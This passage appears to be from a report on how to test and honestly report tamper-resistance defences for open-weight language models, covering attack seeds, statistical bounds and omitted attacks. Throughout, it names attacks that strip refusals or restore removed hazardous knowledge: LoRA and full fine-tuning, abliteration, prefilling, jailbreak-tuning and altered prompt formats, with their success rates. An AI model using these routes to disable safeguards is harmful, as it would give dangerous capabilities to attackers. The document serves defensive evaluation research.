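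No realistic number of seeds can support a claim that covers unlimited retries. The longest attack in Deep Ignorance costs $42 per run by the earlier estimate, so an attacker with $20,000 can run it 476 times. If the study also ran it 476 times and every run failed, the result would still be consistent with the attacker having a chance of success as high as 95%. Lowering that limit to 10% would take roughly 13,500 failed runs with no successes, about 28 times as many runs as the attacker can afford. A developer should therefore state how many runs failed and what bound on $p$ follows. Any stronger claim needs other support, such as evidence that the knowledge isn't in the model.

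An unreliable attack takes more compute on average. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs an average of $1/p$ runs to succeed once, so a defence that cuts $p$ from 100% to 10% multiplies the expected compute by ten. As with a defence that lengthens the attack, this matters only if a single run already takes a lot of compute.

### Attack seeds and defence seeds

The seeds discussed so far vary only the attack. Every run starts from the same released weights, which is the right design for a claim about one particular model because everyone downloads the same file.

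A claim about a method needs defence seeds as well. Most defences involve training, which has its own random choices. Another developer who applies the method to the same starting model will get a slightly different defended copy, which may be stronger or weaker. To find out how much the copies vary, a team has to train the defence several times and attack each copy several times.

The attacker can choose the best attack run but can't choose which trained copy of the model the developer releases. A team testing a defence should therefore take the maximum score across the attack runs on each copy, then report how many copies failed. In this invented example, a team trains one defence three times and attacks each copy with five seeds. The failure threshold is a score of 0.5.

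| Defended copy | Harmfulness in five attack runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.58, 0.14, 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.16, 0.12, 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.11, 0.61, 0.55, 0.14, 0.60 | 0.61 |

Two of the three copies failed, so the method is unreliable. A developer who trained and released only copy 2 could still truthfully report that it had survived five runs, and more attack runs on that copy would not reveal the problem. Even if all three copies had survived, the upper bound on the share of vulnerable copies would be 63% by the same formula.

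The mean has the same limitation. Suppose that the average scores of different copies have a standard deviation of $\sigma_D$, and that repeated attacks on one copy have a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$. With $d$ copies and $a$ attack runs on each, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{d}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{d\,a}}.$$

If $\sigma_D$ is 0.10 and $\sigma_A$ is 0.05, twenty attack runs on one copy give a standard error of 0.10. Splitting the twenty runs evenly across five copies lowers it to 0.046.

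Training more copies costs more than rerunning a short attack but is often affordable. Nguyen and colleagues took between 2.6 and 5.7 hours to apply RepNoise, TAR or BECON to Llama-2-7B. At $4 an hour on one GPU, that is about $10 to $23 per copy.

Their seed comparison also shows why a paper should state which seed it changed. They don't specify whether they retrained the defences for each seed or only repeated the attacks. If they only repeated the attacks, a RepNoise model that looks safe at first will probably fail on a second attack. If they retrained the defence, RepNoise may produce some strong copies and some weak ones, and a developer could test several and release a strong one.

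A developer who does this has to test the chosen copy again with new attack seeds. That copy may have scored best partly because the attacks on it happened to go poorly, in which case the old scores would make it look safer than it is.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports training the same defence twice, each time from a fresh model. After the attack, one copy refused 20% of harmful requests and the other 40%, a gap as large as several of the differences between methods in the paper. But the gap is a difference of only two answers out of ten, and the team sampled the answers at random without a fixed seed, so the copies may be equally good. Asking each copy several hundred questions would have taken little time and could have shown whether they differ.

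Researchers can't assume in advance which kind of randomness matters more. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work on BERT, an older language model, in which changing the fine-tuning seed affected predictions more than changing the original training seed. That work concerned ordinary tasks, and defences against tampering may behave differently. The paper also cites a finding that random sampling of answers flips a model's decision to refuse or comply on about a quarter of prompts. A team that samples answers should therefore generate several per question, or it may mistake this noise for a difference between training runs.

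### When the best run is only lucky

Reporting the maximum can also make an attack look too strong. A run may score high because its seed produced a more harmful model, in which case the high score is real and the attacker can keep the weights. But the model may also have happened to do well on the particular test questions and sampled answers, and that advantage won't carry over when someone uses it.

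Suppose 40 runs produce equally harmful models, and each model is scored on 400 questions. If the scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, each model's score has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 40 scores will be about 2.16 standard errors above the true value on average, so reporting it makes the attack look about 0.04 more harmful than it is. With five runs, the exaggeration is about 0.02.

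An error of 0.04 is negligible if the defended model scores 0.85 and the threshold is 0.5, but it matters if the true value is 0.47, because the best of 40 runs would then appear to cross the threshold. As with the capability limit, the team can correct this by testing the chosen model again on new questions. If the first score was 0.51 and the second is 0.47, the team should report 0.47 as its estimate for that model. It doesn't need to repeat the training, since it is estimating how harmful this particular model is.

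To learn how often the attack works, the team has to train again with new seeds. A setting that came first among 40 single runs was probably a little lucky, so its success rate in that search doesn't reliably predict how well the next attempt will do.

The search by Hossain and colleagues reports the best of 40 trials for most pairs of model and attack. Their trials used different settings, so the calculation for equal runs doesn't apply directly, and picking the best trial probably exaggerates the attack's success less than that calculation suggests. The exaggeration also affects both defended and undefended models, so much of it should cancel when they are compared. But selection and noise could easily produce a gap as small as the one between CRL (0.87) and the undefended model (0.88).

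Choosing which results to repeat can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues added seeds only for the two attacks under which RepNoise had beaten BECON by the widest margin. RepNoise was most likely to have had a lucky first seed on those attacks, so its scores could be expected to get worse with more seeds. The results for the attacks that BECON won still come from one seed. Repeating a random selection of attacks would have been fairer to both defences.

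### Dividing the runs between seeds and settings

With a fixed number of runs, a team can try many settings once or a few settings many times. Suppose that one setting in ten can break a defence, and that each run with such a setting succeeds half the time. If the team has 40 runs and tries 40 random settings once each, it has an 87% chance of at least one success. If it tries eight random settings five times each, it has only a 56% chance, because there is a good chance that none of the eight can work.

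The first runs should go to different settings, and repeat runs should go to the most promising ones. This is why the staged search reserves its five runs per setting for the final attack. Five runs have a 97% chance of at least one success with a setting that works half the time, but only a 41% chance with one that works a tenth of the time.

Five is therefore a reasonable minimum for each final attack, and a team should run more if the attack is cheap. Fifty-nine runs of the most expensive of the three TAR attacks would cost about $170 and, if all of them failed, would lower the upper bound on $p$ from 45% to 5%. At $42 per run, 59 runs would cost about $2,500. A team can stop at the first success if it only wants to know whether a claim is false, but it should complete all its planned runs if it wants to estimate $p$.

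Running more seeds is also worthwhile when the first few disagree, or when the training curves show the kind of early spike that Qi and colleagues found in TAR. In both cases, a different data order or a gentler start might turn a failed run into a successful one.

### Reporting the runs

A study should list the score of every run, including those that crashed or ruined the model. The maximum score is the main result for a worst-case claim, and the individual scores show whether that maximum was typical or rare. With only three or five runs, the list is shorter and more informative than an explanation of the standard deviation.

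The undefended control needs as many runs as the defended model, because the maximum across runs tends to rise with the number of runs. If the defended model gets five runs and the control gets 20, the defence will look better than it is.

*DACE* (2026), a paper on training models to resist harmful prompts, is a good example of this kind of reporting. It compares its method with a rival, using three training seeds for each, and lists every result along with the mean and standard deviation. On one test, the methods differ by 12.83 percentage points, with standard deviations of 1.55 and 0.70. On two measures of ordinary helpfulness, the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds, and the paper describes any ranking on them as noise. The main tables still show single runs, so readers need the appendix to learn which differences are reliable.

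For a tampering test, a full report of the seeds could be as short as this invented one:

> We ran the strongest attack 20 times on the released weights, each time with a new data order and new starting values for LoRA. Harmfulness ranged from 0.08 to 0.41, with a median of 0.12. No run crossed 0.5, so the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 14%. All 20 runs on the undefended control crossed 0.5. On 400 new questions, the most harmful defended model scored 0.38. We trained the defence once, so these results apply only to this model.

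## How should an untested attack be reported?

No study of a defence can run every attack, so readers need to know which attacks were left out and whether leaving them out weakens the claim. They can't learn either from a sentence such as "we leave other attacks to future work".

### Four kinds of omission

Suppose a developer claims that no fine-tuning attack costing up to $1,000 can raise a model's harmfulness above 0.5. An attack can be missing from the evidence for this claim in four ways.

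| Omission | Example | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope | A free tool that edits the weights without training | None, because the claim covers only fine-tuning |
| In scope but not run | LoRA | Nobody knows whether the claim holds for LoRA |
| Run at a smaller budget | A search that cost $10 | The evidence stops at $10 |
| Never shown to work | An attack that also fails on the undefended control | The failure is hardly evidence of resistance |

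An attack leaves the claim intact only if it falls outside the claim's scope. Even then, the claim may be of little use, because anyone deciding whether to release the model also has to worry about the free tool.

The team should fix the scope of its claim before it sees any results. If a LoRA attack succeeds and the team then narrows the claim to exclude LoRA, the narrower claim may well be true. But the team still has to report that the attack succeeded, because attackers can use LoRA whatever the claim covers.

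How much a failed attack proves depends on whether it would have failed anyway. Let $d$ be the probability, before the test, that the defence resists this attack, and let $b$ be the probability that the attack fails even though the defence doesn't resist it. After a failure, the probability that the defence resists is

$$\frac{d}{d + (1-d)\,b}.$$

If $d$ is 20% and $b$ is 50%, one failed attack raises the probability only to 33%. If the team first shows that the attack works on the control, $b$ might fall to 5%, and the same failure would raise the probability to 83%.

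Tamirisa and colleagues show both good and bad practice in the first version of their paper on TAR. They attacked the biology model with text they hadn't used in the defence training, but didn't do this for the chemistry and cybersecurity models. They reported this and explained that they couldn't find an equally good dataset, so a reader can see that the tests in those two subjects were easier.

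They were less clear about a version of TAR that protects refusals. They attacked it five times, always with full fine-tuning on the same 541 conversations, for about 170 to 340 steps. None of the five attacks used LoRA, although it had already broken their biology model. Even without LoRA, the attacked model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests in a jailbreak test, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model. Leaving out LoRA therefore probably didn't change the conclusion, but it could easily have done so if the defence had looked stronger.

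### Attacks that need no training

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* shows how much vulnerability a study can miss when it omits a class of attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav attacked TAR and SEAM, two defences designed to withstand fine-tuning, with two well-known methods that involve no training. Abliteration removes the internal signal behind refusals, and prefilling starts the model's answer for it. They summarise the result as a rise in attack success from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

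The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the 8-billion-parameter Llama models answered before abliteration and after a search of all 96 settings.

| Requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, and on BeaverTails it kept the success rate far below the undefended model's. But TAR made the model more willing to answer HarmBench requests before any attack, so "below 10%" isn't true of every starting score. TAR's results are also uncertain. Another table in the same paper, the source of the earlier figures for 96 settings, lists 68% for AdvBench and 77% for HarmBench for what should be the same search. Depending on which table is right, the attack either barely worked on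 HarmBench or broke the defence.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav built the defended models themselves. Their version of TAR was trained against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps rather than the original 64, and it protected refusals instead of removing biology knowledge. So the experiment doesn't show how the released TAR biology model would respond to the same attack.

Prefilling shows why a control is needed. It raised the undefended 8-billion-parameter model's rates by only 4 to 7 points, so SEAM's low rates under the same attack, between 6% and 10%, can't be credited mainly to the defence. Prefilling worked better on smaller models, where it raised an undefended 3-billion-parameter Llama's rate on BeaverTails from 16% to 37%. To test prefilling properly on the larger model, a team would first have to find a version that works on the control.

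*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar conclusion with three other models: Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its original training; and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard of the same type as SEAM. The study combined malicious instructions with prefilling and, separately, suppressed refusals inside the model. Harmful responses increased substantially. The study recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

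Researchers disagree about whether these attacks fell outside the scope of the original defences. Qi and colleagues read both RepNoise and TAR as covering only fine-tuning, and Tamirisa and colleagues list their focus on fine-tuning as a limitation in an appendix. But the TAR paper's threat model gives the adversary unrestricted access to the weights and mentions fine-tuning only as an example. Kuo, Smith and Yadav conclude that abliteration and prefilling are within the threat model that such defences target.

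So whether the missing attack leaves TAR's claim untested depends on which part of the paper a reader relies on. A team can prevent this by putting the limit in the claim itself, as in "resists full fine-tuning", instead of claiming resistance to tampering and adding the limit in an appendix. It should also have a good reason for leaving out an attack that needs no training. Limited compute is rarely a good reason, because these attacks usually take less compute than a single fine-tuning run.

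### Untested prompts and supplied information

A study can also miss a weakness by using only one prompt format. As described earlier, TAR's first biology model scored about 25% on WMDP with one format and over 45% with another. The standard test compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token. In the chat format, the model mostly replied in ordinary sentences that didn't begin with one of these letters, so the test could understate its knowledge. Qi and colleagues instead had GPT-4o and human readers identify the chosen option from each full reply.

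A developer's claim that a model lacks certain knowledge covers every reasonable way of asking for it. A prompt format the developer hasn't tried is therefore an untested attack, and it requires no training. Qi and colleagues concede that nobody can test every format, but suggest trying a few reasonable ones. The study should list the formats it tried and say how it extracted the answers. It should also name the version of the model, since TAR's second biology model wasn't vulnerable to a change of format.

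Deep Ignorance is a better example of disclosure. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and that the models didn't resist attacks that combined this with fine-tuning. Readers can therefore see that filtering keeps a subject out of the model's memory but offers much less protection against somebody who has the right documents or connects the model to a search tool.

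That limit matters more for biologists than for novices, who may not know which documents to supply. If O'Brien and colleagues had reported only their fine-tuning results, a developer might have relied on filtering against both groups.

### How an average hides a failure

Even when a study runs a successful attack, its reporting can make the success hard to find. For example, TAR's mean biology score of 31.3% is an average over 28 attacks, including the two successful LoRA attacks.

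To see how little those two affect the mean, suppose that both restored the undefended model's full score of 70.5%. The other 26 attacks would then have an average of

$$\frac{28 \times 31.3 - 2 \times 70.5}{26} \approx 28.3.$$

Two complete failures of the defence would have raised the mean by only 3 points. If half of the 28 attacks had used LoRA, and the score for each type of attack had stayed the same, the mean would have been about 49%. The defence would have been no weaker, so the published mean depends heavily on how many versions of each attack the team chose to include.

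Counting the attacks that a defence survived has the same problem. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR resisted 23 of 24 attacks in chemistry and 21 of 24 in cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so these high pass rates can mislead. The counts also hide useful detail. Two of the chemistry attacks used LoRA and only one chemistry attack succeeded, so TAR resisted at least one LoRA attack, and "LoRA breaks TAR" would be too broad a summary for that subject. Listing all 24 scores avoids both mistakes.

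The 28 biology attacks weren't a neutral sample either. The team added some that had broken earlier versions of the defence, and trained the defence against a short form of one of them. That attack mixes text on the forbidden subject with ordinary text. Without this training, the attack raised biology accuracy to 63.9%, and the mean over all 28 attacks was 50.2%. With the training, the figures were 24.7% and 31.3%.

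A report should mark every attack that the developers trained against and separately give the worst score among the other attacks.

A paper's worst result belongs in the abstract, because a busy official may read only that. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, as a sign that policymakers have begun to consider durable safeguards for open models. Tamirisa and colleagues stated in their analysis that TAR wasn't robust to LoRA, and predicted that future work could easily fix this, but they didn't mention the failure in the abstract. Qi and colleagues point out that they also didn't emphasise it in their security claims.

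### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The headline claim for TAR changed between the first edition, in August 2024, and the later conference version.

| | First edition | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Biology attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Length of the attacks | 1,000 steps, with two of 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Mean WMDP biology score after the attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |

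Even the first edition had little evidence for 5,000 steps. Of the 76 attacks the team listed across the three subjects, only two, both in biology, ran for more than 1,000 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues explain the revision in an appendix. Some of the data used to train the defence was contaminated, which led them to release the second biology model. They also found a fault in how their code set the random seed, and saw that results varied at 1,000 steps. In the new version, they averaged each attack's results over three seeds.

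The mean rose by about 4 points even though the attacks were shorter. The rise can't be attributed to any one change, because the defended model, the list of attacks and the number of seeds all changed together.

The new claim is much closer to the evidence, and few developers publish their own mistakes in such detail. But the variation at 1,000 steps matters more to a user of the model than the success at 500 steps. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps on this model adds at most about $1.50, by the earlier cost estimates. A clearer abstract would have said that resistance became unreliable by 1,000 steps.

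Averaging over seeds can also hide a successful run. Running each of 26 attacks three times gives 78 runs. If one run restored the undefended score of 70.5% and the others averaged 35%, the successful run would raise the overall mean by less than half a percentage point.

When a claim changes this much, the authors should state the old claim, the new one and the reason for the change together near the start of the paper. Other people may have cited the first version, and someone who reads only the second has no reason to look for a correction. The same explanation should be on the model's download page, since many people who download the model will never open the paper.

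### Rewriting a limitation statement

In this invented study, a team defends the refusals of an 8-billion-parameter model and tests it with 24 fine-tuning attacks. Twenty use full fine-tuning on harmful examples and have a mean harmfulness of 0.12. Two use LoRA and score 0.58 and 0.66. The last two use jailbreak-tuning and score 0.07 and 0.09, but they do no better on the undefended control. The first draft reads:

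> Our defence makes the model highly resistant to tampering. Across 24 diverse attacks, harmfulness averaged 0.16, far below our threshold of 0.5. No evaluation can cover every attack, and we leave other threat models to future work.

Every number in it is correct. A revised version could read:

> We planned to claim that no fine-tuning attack costing up to $1,000 raises harmfulness above 0.5. This claim is false because LoRA raised harmfulness to 0.66, and it reduced general capability by only 4%. Full fine-tuning on harmful examples reached at most 0.31 across 20 settings, each run for 2,000 steps with three seeds. The score was still rising when we stopped, so a longer attack would probably do better. We draw no conclusion from two jailbreak-tuning attacks, because they also failed on the undefended model. We didn't try fine-tuning on harmless examples, which has broken another defence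 meant to preserve refusals. Our claim never covered direct edits to the weights, which free tools can make, so a developer should test such edits before relying on this defence.

The revised statement is longer, but a developer can use it to decide what to test next. It also includes the original, broader claim. If the team had reported only that its model resists 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning, readers wouldn't have learned that the broader claim had failed.

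The remaining details can go in a table. It needs one row for each class of attack, including those the team didn't run, and usually fits on a page. Scores for individual runs can go in a separate file.

| Attack | Budget per run | Attacker's knowledge | Settings | Seeds per setting | Worst result (control) | Reason for omission | Expected error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
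| Full fine-tuning, harmful data | 2,000 steps, about $3 | Defence method and code | 20 | 3 | 0.31 (0.81) | Stopped before the planned 8,000 steps because of a deadline | Too low, perhaps by a lot, since the score was still rising |
| LoRA, harmful data | 2,000 steps, about $2 | Defence method and code | 2 | 3 | 0.66 (0.82) | Few settings, because the first two succeeded | Too low, but more runs can't rescue the claim |
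| Jailbreak-tuning | 500 steps, under $1 | Weights and public data | 2 | 3 | 0.09 (0.10) | Ran, but never worked on the control | Too low by an unknown amount |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | None | Weights and public data | 0 | 0 | None | Nobody thought of it in time | Probably too low, since a similar attack broke RepNoise |
| Direct edits to the weights | None | Weights and a free tool | 0 | 0 | None | Outside the claim | None for this claim, but the model's overall risk may be higher |

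Omissions can never make the worst case too high, so the most informative part of the last column is the likely size of the error and the reason for expecting it. An attack's success against a similar defence is a reason to expect a large error, while a search whose best score levelled off long ago suggests a small one. A team with no basis for a guess should write "unknown".

A paper should give the real reason an attack was not tested, even if it is a little embarrassing. If the reason was a deadline, an outside team can see that it could run the attack for a few more dollars, whereas "beyond the scope of this work" might mean almost anything. If an attack succeeded and the team later fixed the weakness, the table should still show the old result beside the new one, with the two versions of the defence clearly labelled.

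Reporting in this format takes more work than the reporting in most papers now, but nearly all the information is already in the team's records. The control scores may require new runs. If the team can't do them, it can write "no control" in the sixth column, and readers will know to give that row little weight.

### Does naming an untested attack help attackers?

A list of untested attacks could give an attacker ideas. The worry is stronger for open-weight models than for most software, because the developer can't send out a fix.

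Attackers learn very little from the list when the methods on it are well known. They were using abliteration long before anyone tested it against TAR or SEAM, and free tools for it already exist. Developers and officials are the readers most likely to learn something, since they might otherwise assume that "tamper-resistant" includes resistance to abliteration. A report can also name a class of attack without giving the data, settings or code that would make an attack easy to run.

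Publishing a weakness can also help defenders, because they can't try to fix a problem they don't know about. Kuo, Smith and Yadav went on to propose a form of training that includes abliteration and can be added to existing defences. They report that it cut the success rates of the attacks they tested by 10% to 20%, which is a modest improvement.

The case for secrecy is much stronger when a team has found a new method that works, the model is already public, and the ability the method releases is dangerous. Few attackers might have thought of the method on their own. The team should then give the details privately to the developer and to other developers who use the same defence, and leave them out of the paper. It should still publish that the defence failed, so that people don't keep relying on a safeguard the team knows is broken.

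Secrecy can also become an excuse for a weak evaluation, since readers can't check an attack they aren't allowed to see. An independent evaluator could examine the withheld work and confirm the budget, the control and the worst score. The public table would then list those figures in a row marked "method withheld".

If the weights aren't public yet, the team should send its list of untested attacks to the developer before publishing it. The developer can run the attacks that need little compute and delay the release if any succeeds. A staged release, such as the one Thinking Machines planned for Inkling 2 Small, leaves some time for this.

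Developers also have a reason to stay vague because candour invites criticism. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR for their case studies because both papers define their threat models clearly and say where the defences fail. Both defences therefore have a public record of failure that vaguer competitors may lack, but lacking one doesn't make those competitors stronger. Conferences and journals could reduce this disadvantage for candid developers by asking every paper on tamper resistance for the same table.
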